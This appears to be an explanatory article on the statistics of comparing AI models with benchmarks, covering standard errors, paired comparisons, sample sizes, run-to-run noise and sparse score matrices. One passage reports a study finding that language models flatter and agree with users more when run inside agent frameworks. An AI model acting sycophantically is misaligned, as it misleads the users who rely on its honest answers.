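# Benchmark proliferation and statistical power in comparing AI systems

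## What does it mean to compare AI systems with enough statistical power?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. Benchmarks test things such as school mathematics, programming, medical knowledge and the refusal of dangerous requests. A company that releases a new model usually publishes its scores on dozens of them. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) counts 40 rows of language benchmarks in Alibaba's report on its model Qwen3.5 and 43 in Moonshot AI's report on Kimi K2.5. Customers, regulators and other researchers use these tables to learn which model is better at what, but the differences in scores are only meaningful if the tests are large enough and enough models have taken them.

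### One test, two models

Two hypothetical language models, A and B, take a test of 100 true-or-false questions, called items. A program called an evaluation harness, such as Inspect or Moonshot, sends the items to each model and marks the answers against a key. A answers 50 items correctly and B answers 52, so their scores are 50% and 52%. B would rank above A on a leaderboard, which is a published list of models ranked by scores like these.

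The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, published the guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in 2026. The guide uses "evaluation" for the set of questions and notes that others call it a "benchmark".

Scores also depend on the harness, which is easy to overlook. If one harness accepts "True, because..." and another accepts only the single word, the same answers get different scores. According to Zeng and Papailiopoulos, changing the harness can shift a model's score on the same benchmark by more than five points, which is over twice B's lead. So if two laboratories tested A and B separately, each with its own harness, the comparison may be off by several points no matter how many questions the benchmark has.

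### What a two-point lead is worth

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses the figures of 50 and 52 to illustrate that B is not reliably better than A, even if both models would answer each question the same way every time. The 100 questions are a sample from a much larger set that the test's makers could equally well have written. Another sample would contain a few more or a few fewer of the questions A gets right. The sampling error is the difference between a model's score on this sample and its score on the whole set.

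The standard error is the typical size of a test's sampling error. It can be estimated even though the error on a particular test can't be observed, and it shrinks as the number of items grows. For a model that gets half of 100 items right, the standard error is five percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score, so this model's interval runs from roughly 40% to 60%. Across many such tests, about 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the model's true rate.

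B's score also has error, so the standard error of the difference between the two scores is larger, about seven points. The confidence interval for B's lead runs from about −12 to +16 points. Researchers call a difference statistically significant when the interval excludes zero, and this one includes it, so B's lead is not statistically significant.

B did win in one sense, since 52 is more than 50. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Occasionally the exact questions are the ones that matter, as in Wang's example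 of a driving theory test whose questions are public. But most people who consult a leaderboard want to know how a model will do on new questions, so sampling error matters to them.

Because A and B took the same test, a more careful analyst would use a paired comparison, which is based on the difference between them on each item. Suppose A and B are both right or both wrong on 80 of the items, B alone is right on 11, and A alone is right on 9. The lead is still two points, but its standard error falls to about 4.5 because the calculation now accounts for hard questions lowering both models' scores together. The interval narrows to about −7 to +11, which still includes zero.

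Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a stated size when that difference exists. The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true difference that a comparison would detect with a stated power, conventionally 80%. For the 100-item test, it is about 20 points if the analyst ignores the pairing and about 12 if the analyst uses it. A finding of "no significant difference" from this test is therefore very weak evidence about whether B is truly five points better.

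Low power also means that the differences that reach significance tend to be overstated. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a poll. Suppose that 65% of all people prefer system B to system A. A poll of 100 people will show a significant preference for B more than 80% of the time, and a poll of 25 people only about 30% of the time. But with 25 people, B needs at least 18 votes, or 72%, to reach significance, so every poll of that size that finds the preference also overstates it. Card and colleagues found reason to suspect the same problem in real benchmarks. On MRPC, a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases, with 1,725 items, they estimated a minimum detectable difference of about 1.6 points over the best system of the day. Papers that claimed an improvement reported gains of about 0.6 points on average.

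### Many models, many benchmarks

Together, leaderboards and release reports form a much larger table than the one for A and B, called a score matrix. Each row is a model, each column is a benchmark, and each cell holds the model's score on that benchmark if someone has measured it. Here is an invented example, in which Test 1 is the true-or-false test from above.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 |
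|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 61 | 72 | – | – |
| Model B | 52 | 58 | – | 66 | – |
| Model C | – | – | 70 | – | 81 |
| Model D | 47 | – | – | 63 | – |

Ten of the 20 cells hold a score, so the fill rate is 50%. Shared coverage is the number of benchmarks on which two models both have a score. It is two for A and B, one for A and C, and zero for C and D, so nobody can compare C with D directly. Comparing them indirectly through A, which shares Test 3 with C and Test 1 with D, requires assuming that the two tests measure much the same thing.

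Real score matrices are emptier. In the public record that Zeng and Papailiopoulos assembled in May 2026, with 188 models and 316 benchmarks, only 7.6% of the cells were filled. The filled cells also cluster, because popular models tend to have scores on popular benchmarks. Two popular models may share dozens of benchmarks while two obscure ones share none, which the overall fill rate doesn't show. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) notes that even in a denser version of the same collection, with 83 models, 49 benchmarks and a third of the cells filled, too few models share scores to estimate well how the benchmarks correlate.

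### Items, runs and models

A comparison of AI systems can use too few benchmark items, too few runs of each model, or too few models. Each shortage undermines a different kind of claim.

A benchmark needs enough items to support a claim that one system beats another on it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compares two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on MATH, a set of 5,000 mathematics problems, and Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Galleon's smaller lead is better supported because its confidence interval, +1.2 to +3.8 points, excludes zero, while the HumanEval interval runs from about seven points in Dreadnought's favour to one point in Galleon's. Using a standard sample-size formula and plausible assumptions, Miller calculates that a benchmark needs about 1,000 items to detect a three-point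 difference.

Many benchmarks are smaller than that, and a few of their makers limit their claims accordingly. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in twelve languages, has 322 items in its main test. At a stricter significance level than the usual 5%, the test can detect differences of at least 3.6 points among the top five systems, but the largest gap between them is 2.8 points. Each language has only about 26 items, so *PolyRoute* does not rank systems by language. Adding more items of the same kind does not help once a benchmark is saturated, meaning that it no longer separates the best models because they all get nearly everything right.

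Repeated runs test whether a score is stable. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. The International Network warns that some variation persists even when the temperature (the control on that randomness) is set to zero, for instance because of how a provider batches requests. Zeng and Papailiopoulos put the effect at one to three points between runs with identical prompts. A replication, meaning a new run of the same model on the same benchmark by the same or another evaluator, shows how much of a score is due to this kind of chance. A replication by another evaluator can also reveal differences in the harness.

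Wang divides the total noise in a score into prediction noise, which comes from the model's varying answers to a given question, and data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging over many runs reduces only prediction noise, so extra runs can't replace extra questions. A model could take the 100-item test fifty times and average a very steady 52%, but still score that high only because the questions happened to suit it. Across a large number of model pairs, however, Wang found that prediction noise is typically larger than data noise when the comparison is paired. Extra runs therefore often make the comparison between A and B more precise as well, although the data noise remains.

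People often make claims about how a benchmark behaves across models without noticing that these are a different kind of claim. They may claim, for instance, that a benchmark's scores rise with model size, that the scores predict usefulness at work, or that some training method lowers them for models in general. The number of models limits such claims, because each model counts as one observation, however many items it answered.

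*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) had enough statistical power for one of its tests but not for another. The first tested whether models flatter and agree with users more when they run inside an agent framework. With 1,200 answers in each condition, pooled over six models, the study found a rise of 12.8 points, far more than chance would produce. The second tested for a ceiling effect, in which models that start high have less room to rise. It had only six data points, one per model, so asking the same models more questions would hardly have helped. The correlation was −0.16, with a confidence interval from about −0.85 to +0.70, which is compatible with a strong relation in either direction. By the study's own calculation, it would take about 29 models to detect even a fairly strong correlation of 0.5 with 80% power.

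### The worry about ever more benchmarks

Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that evaluations can cost thousands of dollars and take several days. The International Network advises evaluators to weigh the number of items and repeated trials against their budget, but it does not say what evaluators with little money should prioritize.

When the number of benchmarks grows but the budget doesn't, any two models tend to have fewer tests in common. Suppose evaluators can pay for 400 runs a year, where a run is one model on one benchmark, and they test each of 40 models on ten benchmarks picked at random. With 20 benchmarks available, each is run on 20 models on average, and two models have an average of five tests in common. With 100 benchmarks, each is run on four models on average, and two models have an average of one test in common. Neither case leaves money for repeat runs, but with 20 benchmarks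 the evaluators could drop a few and repeat the rest.

The strongest version of the worry is that these shortages make one another worse. A limited budget is spread over more and more benchmarks, so each one gets little use. Few people then look closely at its items, and a wrong answer key or a faulty harness can go unnoticed for years. Without repeated runs, nobody learns which score gaps were noise. Benchmark makers also compete for a limited number of expert question-writers, which keeps the tests small. The public then sees a growing number of scores, each from one run on a small and barely examined test, and rankings that a different sample of questions would reorder. Statistical tests could expose some of these problems, but *Measuring what matters*, an Oxford Internet Institute review of 445 language-model benchmarks, found that only 16% used them in their comparisons. *AISafetyBenchExplorer*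 (2026), a catalogue of safety benchmarks, makes the milder claim that where the upkeep and measurement design of benchmarks are unstable, "benchmark abundance does not automatically produce more reliable evidence".

This worry rests partly on an empirical claim that can be checked by counting, namely that evaluators spread their work over many benchmarks and do little on each. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, found that 63.2% of the benchmarks in 2025 release announcements were each used by only one developer. AI models for satellite images and other geographic data are an extreme case. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) found 401 benchmarks in 152 papers, with an average of 2.6 evaluations each. These counts cover only what developers and authors chose to publish. Companies run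 many more tests in private, and those may overlap either more or less than the published ones.

Testing only a few models on a benchmark does not necessarily weaken the statistical comparison between them. A benchmark with 5,000 sound items can settle which of two models, A and B, is better at it even if no other model has been tested, while one with 164 items will still fail to separate neighbours on the leaderboard after 200 models have been tested. A new benchmark also adds items to the comparison between A and B if both are tested on it.

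## How many benchmarks are there, and how many models has each one tested?

No one keeps a complete register of AI benchmarks, so every count depends on where the researchers looked. Recent counts range from 231 benchmarks that leading developers advertised in 2025 to 2,273 in a large public store of results. A few of these benchmarks have scores for hundreds or even thousands of models, but most have far fewer, and the models scored often differ from one benchmark to another.

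### What developers advertise

Baack and colleagues read the public announcements of 139 models released in 2025 by 11 prominent developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek. They recorded every benchmark by hand and counted 231 after merging variants of the same test. Twenty-seven of the announcements contained no benchmarks.

Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) were each used by only one developer, so they don't help compare one developer's models with another's. Eighty-nine (38.5%) appeared in just one release, and only about 17 appeared in the announcements of six or more developers.

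The most popular benchmark was AIME 2025, a set of problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which appeared in 46.8% of releases. The percentages fit a total of 94 releases rather than 139, apparently because the researchers counted different sizes of the same model as one release. The tenth most common benchmark, a translated version of the general-knowledge test MMLU, appeared in 24.5% of releases, and the fifteenth, a mathematics test called HMMT 2025, appeared in 16.0%. If developers had picked their benchmarks independently of one another, two releases chosen at random would both include AIME 2025 about 22% of the time and HMMT 2025 less than 3% of the time.

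Most of the benchmarks were recent, with 28.1% coming out in 2025 and another 31.6% in 2024, which explains some of the fragmentation. Other developers had only a few weeks to report a score on a benchmark from November 2025 before the study's period ended, so some of the 89 single-release benchmarks have probably gained users since. Turnover was fastest in tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps. All 12 benchmarks of agents' strategic planning dated from 2025.

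Developers also advertise scores on tests they built themselves. Baack and colleagues found 36 benchmarks that a developer had wholly or partly created and then used on its own model. Just over half of these came out in 2025, and OpenAI alone highlighted ten of its own. Developers may be reluctant to report scores on a rival's test, which could explain at most 36, or about a quarter, of the 146 benchmarks with a single user, so it can't be the main reason for the fragmentation.

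The study covers only announcements. It excludes private tests and model cards, the technical documents that accompany a release and contain many more scores. Developers tend to report safety results only in model cards, and none of the 231 benchmarks was a safety test. A benchmark's absence from an announcement therefore doesn't show that the developer didn't run it. The figures measure how much a reader of the announcements could compare, which is much less than the developers know.

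### What the public stores hold

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a far larger collection. Volunteers gather results from academic papers, leaderboards and evaluation harness logs, and convert them to one format. On 4 May 2026 the collection held results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks.

The store had about 230,000 results. There were more than 50 million possible pairs of model and benchmark, and the store had results for less than 0.5% of them. The average model had about ten results and the average benchmark about a hundred, but the results were unevenly spread. The 25 most used benchmarks accounted for a quarter of all results, and the other 2,248 accounted for the rest. GPT-4o, the most tested model, had 4,443 results.

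Much of the best-covered part of the store comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard, run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Hugging Face tested 4,574 models on the same six benchmarks, producing 27,444 results. Any two of these models therefore share at least six benchmarks, whereas two models picked at random from the rest of the store are likely to share none.

Both counts are approximate. The list of most tested models has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", and another for "Human", so the count of 22,235 models is probably too high. The benchmark count also includes some duplicates, but it leaves out tests that nobody has contributed. About 71% of the results come from the research-paper site alphaXiv, and Batzner and colleagues say coverage is strongest for text-based tests of single models. The store has much less on images, human preferences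 between answers, and several AI agents working together.

The research group Epoch AI keeps a smaller and more uniform collection. It runs some benchmarks itself, with the same setup for every model, and takes other scores from outside sources whose setups vary. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), a study of what AI services cost relative to their quality, lists 64 benchmarks and the number of models scored on each. Epoch ran many of these tests. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, has scores for 255 models, and FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, has scores for 101. Adversarial NLI, a 2019 test of whether one sentence follows from another, has only 11, which come from the laboratories that built the models.

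Even Epoch's collection lacks scores for most model-benchmark pairs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a version that excludes models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. That version still has only 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which covers about 19% of the possible pairs. The average model has scores on about seven benchmarks.

The fill rate depends heavily on who runs the tests. The first three rows of this table come from *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, which assembles several score matrices from public results.

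| Collection | Models | Benchmarks | Fill rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One leaderboard's results on the subjects of MMLU | 5,452 | 57 subjects | 100% |
| A leaderboard for text-embedding models | 263 | 56 | 77% |
| Nine leaderboards merged by model name | 118 | 114 | 31% |
| Epoch AI's data, without thinly tested models | 179 | 38 | 19% |
| Public record collected by Zeng and Papailiopoulos, unfiltered | 188 | 316 | 8% |
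| *Every Eval Ever* | 22,235 | 2,273 | under 0.5% |

The matrix is full when one organization runs every test on every model. The share of filled cells falls as more organizations contribute, because each chooses its own models and tests. A low fill rate is therefore a poor measure of how much testing people have done. The MMLU matrix and *Every Eval Ever* hold a similar number of scores, roughly 310,000 and 230,000, but any two models in the MMLU matrix have 57 subjects in common.

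### Two specialized fields

Research on robots and on satellite images shows two different ways for a field to end up with little shared coverage.

Robot-control models take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. *vla-eval* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) collected the published results for such models on 17 benchmarks. An AI agent went through 1,704 papers that cite at least one of the benchmarks, and a person reviewed every entry. The resulting leaderboard has 657 scores for a little over 509 models. 81% of the models had a score on only one benchmark, and 6% had scores on three or more. Only three models had scores on five or more.

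These benchmarks have about 39 scores each on average, but the average model has only 1.3. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the work each extra benchmark requires. Every benchmark has its own simulator and software requirements, which often conflict with those of other benchmarks, and most robot-control models need additional training for each benchmark before they can attempt it. A small team rarely has the resources to do this several times.

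The 81% may overstate the problem somewhat, because a model with one score on the leaderboard could have been tested on benchmarks that aren't among the 17. But two models' scores on the same benchmark aren't always comparable. SimplerEnv, one of the most common benchmarks, has three robot configurations, and scores from different configurations can't be compared.

Geospatial researchers seldom test on the same benchmarks. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* covers 152 papers with 1,046 evaluations, an average of nearly seven per paper but only 2.6 per benchmark. The three most popular benchmarks account for 10.6% of all evaluations. Of the 143 papers whose benchmark overlap could be measured, 50 (35%) used none of the ten most common benchmarks.

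The authors found their papers through earlier surveys, citation searches and expert suggestions. They used language models to extract the details and checked the cases where the models disagreed. They left out paywalled publications that they couldn't collect data from at scale, and they didn't try to cover private or operational use.

The number of geospatial benchmarks that appear in only one paper rose from 13 in 2022 to 98 in 2025. Some of that increase is due to timing, because other researchers had little chance to reuse a 2025 benchmark before the survey ended. But the survey also measured how unevenly researchers spread their evaluations across benchmarks each year. Use did not become more concentrated after 2023, as it would have if the field were settling on a common set of tests.

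Robot researchers need easier ways to run a second and third test, which Choi and colleagues' software offers. Geospatial researchers already run about seven tests per paper, so they could increase their shared coverage with little extra work by agreeing on a few that everyone runs.

### How many models a new benchmark starts with

A benchmark's first scores usually come from the people who made it. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), a newsletter that tracks benchmark releases, listed 292 new benchmarks in its 4 July 2026 issue. The first 49 on the list each tested between 4 and 37 models, with a median of 13, and 43 of them tested 20 or fewer.

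This is only a rough guide. The first 49 entries aren't a random sample, the counts are the newsletter's own, and they sometimes include a human baseline or a specialized program as a model. But a typical figure of 10 to 20 is plausible, since the makers of a benchmark usually pay for every run themselves.

With 13 models, the makers can compare 78 pairs, but they still have only 13 observations for any claim about models in general.

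The same well-known models also seem to appear in many benchmarks. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview or GPT-5.4 is at the top of 18 of the 49 entries. A new benchmark therefore adds to the shared coverage of a few well-known models, while a less famous model may appear in only one paper.

### Why the gaps are not random

The empty cells in a score matrix follow patterns, most obviously over time. Such gaps can favour some models, whereas gaps scattered at random would only make comparisons less precise. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected the scores of 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks. MMLU, which dates from 2020, had scores for 77% of the models, while SWE-bench Verified, a newer test in which models fix faults in real software, had scores for 21%.

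Some of the gaps for old models were unavoidable, because tests such as GPQA didn't exist when those models came out. Researchers could run the old models on the new tests now, but few people want the results enough to pay for them, and some developers no longer offer their old models.

New models, by contrast, lack scores on old tests because developers stop reporting results once a test is saturated and another near-perfect score is of little interest. HellaSwag, ARC and WinoGrande, standard tests of common sense and simple science in the early years of language models, have no scores for the late models in Krakauer's matrix. If the rows are ordered by release date and the columns by the tests' age, the scores therefore tend to lie in a diagonal band. Models released a few months apart share many tests, but those released several years apart may share none.

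Developers' choices create further gaps. In Baack and colleagues' data, GPQA Diamond was the most popular benchmark among Western developers but the eighth most popular among Chinese ones. MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, ranked second among Western developers and thirtieth among Chinese ones. LiveCodeBench, a programming test, ranked first among models whose weights anyone can download and fourteenth among closed models.

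Many such choices are innocent. The developer of a model that can't process images has no MMMU score to report, and a company that sells programming tools will naturally emphasize programming. But a developer can also run a test and leave out a score it dislikes. Baack and colleagues argue that developers now use benchmarks partly to tell a story about progress. No collection of published scores, including theirs, can show how often developers withhold bad results, because that would require internal records.

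### What the gaps do to an average

The simplest way to rank models across many benchmarks is to average each model's available scores, but this can mislead when models have taken different tests. In the invented score matrix in the previous section, Model A averaged 61 on three tests (50, 61 and 72), and Model C averaged 75.5 on two (70 and 81). But on Test 3, the only test both took, A scored 72 and C scored 70. C's average may be higher only because it didn't take Tests 1 and 2, which were harder for every model that took them.

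In real data, this problem tends to work against newer models. Their developers drop easy tests and add hard ones, so a new model's average can be lower than an older, weaker model's if the older model was tested only on the easy ones. Plotting these averages over time could make progress appear to have slowed or reversed when only the tests had changed.

Selective reporting biases the average in the developer's favour, even when every published score is accurate, and the bias grows with the number of benchmarks available. Suppose a new model is as good as its rival overall, and the differences between their scores on ten benchmarks vary around zero with a standard deviation of three points. If the developer reports only the model's five best results against the rival, the model will appear to lead by about 2.2 points on average. If the developer can choose the best five from 20 benchmarks,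 the apparent lead grows to about 3.6 points.

A more careful analyst would average only over benchmarks that have scores for every model. That removes the difference in difficulty, but it leaves very little data. After removing models and benchmarks with few scores, Zeng and Papailiopoulos had a matrix of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 23.3% of the cells filled. They then looked for the largest blocks with no gaps. They could keep 42 models with 4 benchmarks, but only 11 models with 7 benchmarks, 7 models with 10 benchmarks, and 6 models with 13 benchmarks.

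*One Capability or Many?* (2026), a study of whether tests of economically useful work measure something distinct, had the same limitation. It began with 12 benchmarks and 421 model configurations (models with particular settings). Of these configurations, 409 had scores on the same nine benchmarks, but only 96 had scores on all 12. Adding MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, would have reduced the number to 66 at most, so the authors left it out of the main analysis.

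The models that remain after this kind of filtering are unlikely to be typical, because they tend to be recent enough to have been run on the new tests and prominent enough for someone to have run all of them. A finding about the 96 complete configurations may not hold for the other 325. *One Capability or Many?* describes the gaps in its data as structural and for that reason does not fill them with estimates.

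The most direct solution is to run the missing tests. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) did this for 51 models and 12 benchmarks relevant to machines that act in the physical world. Published sources provided 405 scores, enough to fill 66% of the matrix. The paper used the median for the 25 cells where sources disagreed. It then added 159 scores from its own tests, which raised the fill rate to 92%.

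Some of the remaining gaps in the scores follow a pattern. In the InternVL3.5 family, most versions with up to 30 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) have all 12 scores. The versions with 38 billion and 241 billion parameters have only the nine that were already public, probably because larger models cost more to run.

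## How many questions and repeated runs does it take to tell two models apart?

Under one plausible set of assumptions, a benchmark needs about 3,900 items to reliably detect a three-point difference between two models if each model answers every item once, or about 1,300 if each answers every item ten times. Real models tend to agree with each other more than those assumptions imply, which lowers the requirement for single answers to somewhere between 1,400 and 2,200 items. Most benchmarks for AI agents are smaller than even that, since the leading ones often contain fewer than 1,000 tasks, as Wang notes.

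### The standard error of a score

A right answer usually counts as 1 and a wrong answer as 0. If a model has probability p of answering a randomly chosen item correctly, its score on one item has a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of p(1 − p). Averaging over n independent items divides the variance by n, and the standard error is the square root of the result:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

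With 100 items and a p of one half, the standard error is five points, as in the first section's example. With 400 items it is 2.5 points, so halving the error takes four times as many items. A score of 90% on 100 items has a standard error of three points, because p(1 − p) shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1.

The formula works only for right-or-wrong scoring. If items can earn partial credit, the analyst has to calculate the variance from the item scores. Miller found that Meta's report on its Llama 3 models applied the formula to partial-credit tests as well, which tends to make the error bars too wide.

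If two models take separate sets of items, the variance of the difference between their scores is the sum of the two scores' variances. If each score has a standard error of five points, the difference has a standard error of √(5² + 5²), or about seven points.

### Why it helps to use the same items

In a paired comparison, the difference on each item is +1 if only B was right, −1 if only A was right, and 0 if they did equally well. The variance of these differences is

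Var(B − A) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The last term, the covariance, is positive when the models tend to succeed and fail on the same items. It removes the variance that comes from items being hard or easy for both models.

When two models have similar scores, the standard error of the difference is approximately the square root of the number of items they disagree on, divided by n. In the first section's example, A and B disagreed on 20 of 100 items, so the standard error was √20 / 100, or about 4.5 points. If their successes had been unrelated, they would have disagreed on about 50 items, and the standard error would have been √50 / 100, or about 7 points, the same as without pairing. Pairing therefore reduces the standard error only to the extent that the models tend to fail the same items. If one model tended to succeed where the other failed, the paired standard error would be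 larger than the unpaired one.

Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that models with similar overall accuracy also do similarly on individual items, probably because their developers use similar data and methods. On many benchmarks, the standard error of the paired difference is about the same as the standard error of one model's score, so a reader can estimate it even when a leaderboard publishes only totals. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so a model that solves 75% of them has a standard error of about 1.9 points, and a rival's lead has to exceed about 3.8 points to be statistically significant. Wang tested this rule only on benchmarks with right and wrong answers, and it has exceptions.

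### Miller's sample-size formula

Significance concerns a difference that someone has already observed. A benchmark's maker needs to know in advance how many items will reveal a difference of a given size, which depends on statistical power. Miller gives this formula for a paired comparison:

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

- n is the number of independent items.
- z_α/2 sets the significance level. It is 1.96 for the usual 5%.
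- z_β sets the power. It is 0.84 for 80%.
- ω² is the variance, from item to item, of the true difference between the models, meaning the difference between their long-run success rates on an item.
- σ_A² and σ_B² are the models' answer noise, which is the variance between runs that the first section called prediction noise, averaged over the items.
- K_A and K_B are the numbers of runs per item.
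- δ is the true difference that the evaluator wants to detect.

Only the answer-noise terms shrink with repeated runs. And because δ is squared, detecting half the difference takes four times as many items.

Miller's example has 198 items, a ω² of 1/9 and answer noise of 1/6 for each model. With one run per item, the bracketed terms add up to 1/9 + 1/6 + 1/6, or 0.444. Dividing by 198 and taking the square root gives 0.047, and multiplying by 2.8 (the sum of the two z values) gives a minimum detectable difference of about 13 points. With ten runs per item, the bracketed terms add up to 0.144, and the minimum detectable difference falls to about 7.5 points. Unlimited runs would lower it only to 6.6 points.

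The same assumptions show what it takes to detect a three-point difference:

| Runs per item | Items needed | Answers needed from each model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,900 | 3,900 |
| 2 | 2,400 | 4,800 |
| 10 | 1,300 | 13,000 |
| Unlimited | 970 | – |

Miller's advice that a new benchmark should have at least 1,000 items, mentioned in the first section, comes from the last row. That advice assumes no answer noise. An evaluator who runs each model once needs about four times as many items.

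Miller's value of 1/9 for ω² should be 1/12 under the paper's own assumptions. The paper assumes that each model's success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives them a variance of 1/12, and that the two models' rates have a correlation of 0.5. ω² is then 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 0.5 × 1/12 = 1/12. A value of 1/9 would require a correlation of one third. The correction makes little difference with one run per item, because answer noise accounts for most of the total variance. The minimum detectable difference becomes 12.9 points, and detecting a three-point difference takes about 3,600 items. The correction matters more when there is no answer noise, because the number of items needed falls from 970 to about 730.

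It matters more whether real models behave like the ones in the example. Miller's inputs give a total variance of 0.444 with one run per item, but Wang's rule of thumb gives only 0.25 for models that get half the items right and 0.16 for models that get 80% right. With those variances, detecting a three-point difference takes about 2,200 and 1,400 items respectively. Detecting a one-point difference takes nine times as many, so at least 12,000.

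### How much scores change from run to run

Several groups have recently measured run-to-run noise directly. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They combined three models with two scaffolds (the software that lets a model use tools) and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. The standard deviation between runs was typically one to two points.

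If two agents each have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. Even on this fixed set of tasks, a lead of less than four points could easily be luck. Detecting a true two-point difference on the same tasks with 80% power would take about nine runs of each agent, which is expensive. Bjarnason and colleagues point out that many papers claim improvements of two or three points from a single run.

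An agent can also get similar scores in each run while solving a different set of tasks each time. One of the agents, DeepSWE-preview on the R2E-Gym scaffold, solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. In five attempts it would solve 52.9% of the tasks at least once, but only 15.5% every time.

Scores on smaller tests fluctuate more. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 runs of one configuration on LiveMCPBench, which has 95 tasks that require a model to use software tools. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. That is about the variation expected if each task had an independent 69% chance of success. Some of the variation came from the grading rather than the agent. LiveMCPBench uses a language model as a judge, and the judge writes new marking criteria for each task on every run, so the same work could get different marks.

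Models also differ in how much their scores vary between runs. *When Elo Lies* (2026) tested models three times on the same eight contests from the programming site Codeforces and gave them ratings like those of chess players. MiniMax-M2 had an average rating of 1,832 in the first run and 1,483 in the third, while Kimi K2 stayed between 1,919 and 1,948. With only three runs per model, these ranges are rough, but they suggest that evaluators can't assume the noise measured for one model applies to the rest.

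### When repeated runs are worth the money

Studies seem at first to disagree about how much repeated runs help. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on 99 recent programming problems from the practice site LeetCode, with two versions of the prompt and five runs of each. They calculated that unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval around a typical model's score by only 14%, and by 23% at most. Wang finds large gains. On the 164 programming problems in HumanEval, a lead has to be about 11 points to reach significance without pairing, about eight with pairing, and only two to four with both pairing and averaging over many runs.

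The results differ mainly because Zhou and colleagues' figures are for one model's score, while Wang's are for the difference between two models' scores. In Zhou and colleagues' data, a model passed or failed the same problem on all five runs about 80% of the time, so most of the uncertainty in its score came from which problems were on the test. Repeated runs can't reduce that uncertainty, but much of it cancels out in a paired comparison because the two models tend to find the same problems hard. The random variation between runs, which repetition does reduce, doesn't cancel out.

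Suppose that differences between items contribute 0.15 to the variance of each model's score and answer noise contributes 0.05, a ratio close to the typical one in Zhou and colleagues' data. Unlimited runs would reduce the variance of one model's score from 0.20 to 0.15 and narrow its interval by 13%. If the two models' success rates have a correlation of 0.9, then in a paired comparison the items contribute only 0.03 to the variance of the difference, while answer noise contributes 0.10. Unlimited runs would reduce that variance from 0.13 to 0.03 and narrow the interval by about half.

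Repetition is therefore most useful for comparing closely related models, such as two versions of one model. In one of Wang's examples, two training runs started from the same model, and the difference between them on SWE-bench Verified was not quite significant. Averaging over five consecutive saved versions from each run made the difference highly significant.

Temperature also matters. Zhou and colleagues used a fairly low setting of 0.3 and warn that their results may not hold at higher ones. On CRUXEval, another programming benchmark, Wang found that answer noise was the larger component of the total noise at a temperature of 0.8 and the smaller one at 0.2, but that the total was about the same.

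Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make scores more stable. If a model's success rates on a true-or-false test are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then at a temperature of zero it always gives its likelier answer and gets each item either always right or always wrong. The answer noise disappears, but the variance between items triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance is still 1/4, and repeated runs can no longer reduce it. Lowering the temperature can also change what the test measures. On one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at a temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at zero, and Bjarnason and colleagues found that its scores still varied between runs at zero.

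For some multiple-choice tests, evaluators can remove answer noise without the extra compute of repeated runs. If the model answers immediately, without writing out its reasoning, and the evaluator can see the probability it assigns to each option, the evaluator can use the probability of the correct option as the score.

In other cases, the choice between more runs and more items depends on what each costs. Zhou and colleagues estimate that on their benchmark, a second run becomes worthwhile when a new, checked problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a model answer. A problem written by an expert costs far more than that. They recommend starting with two or three runs, which is enough to estimate how much of the noise comes from variation in the answers, before deciding how to spend the rest of the budget.

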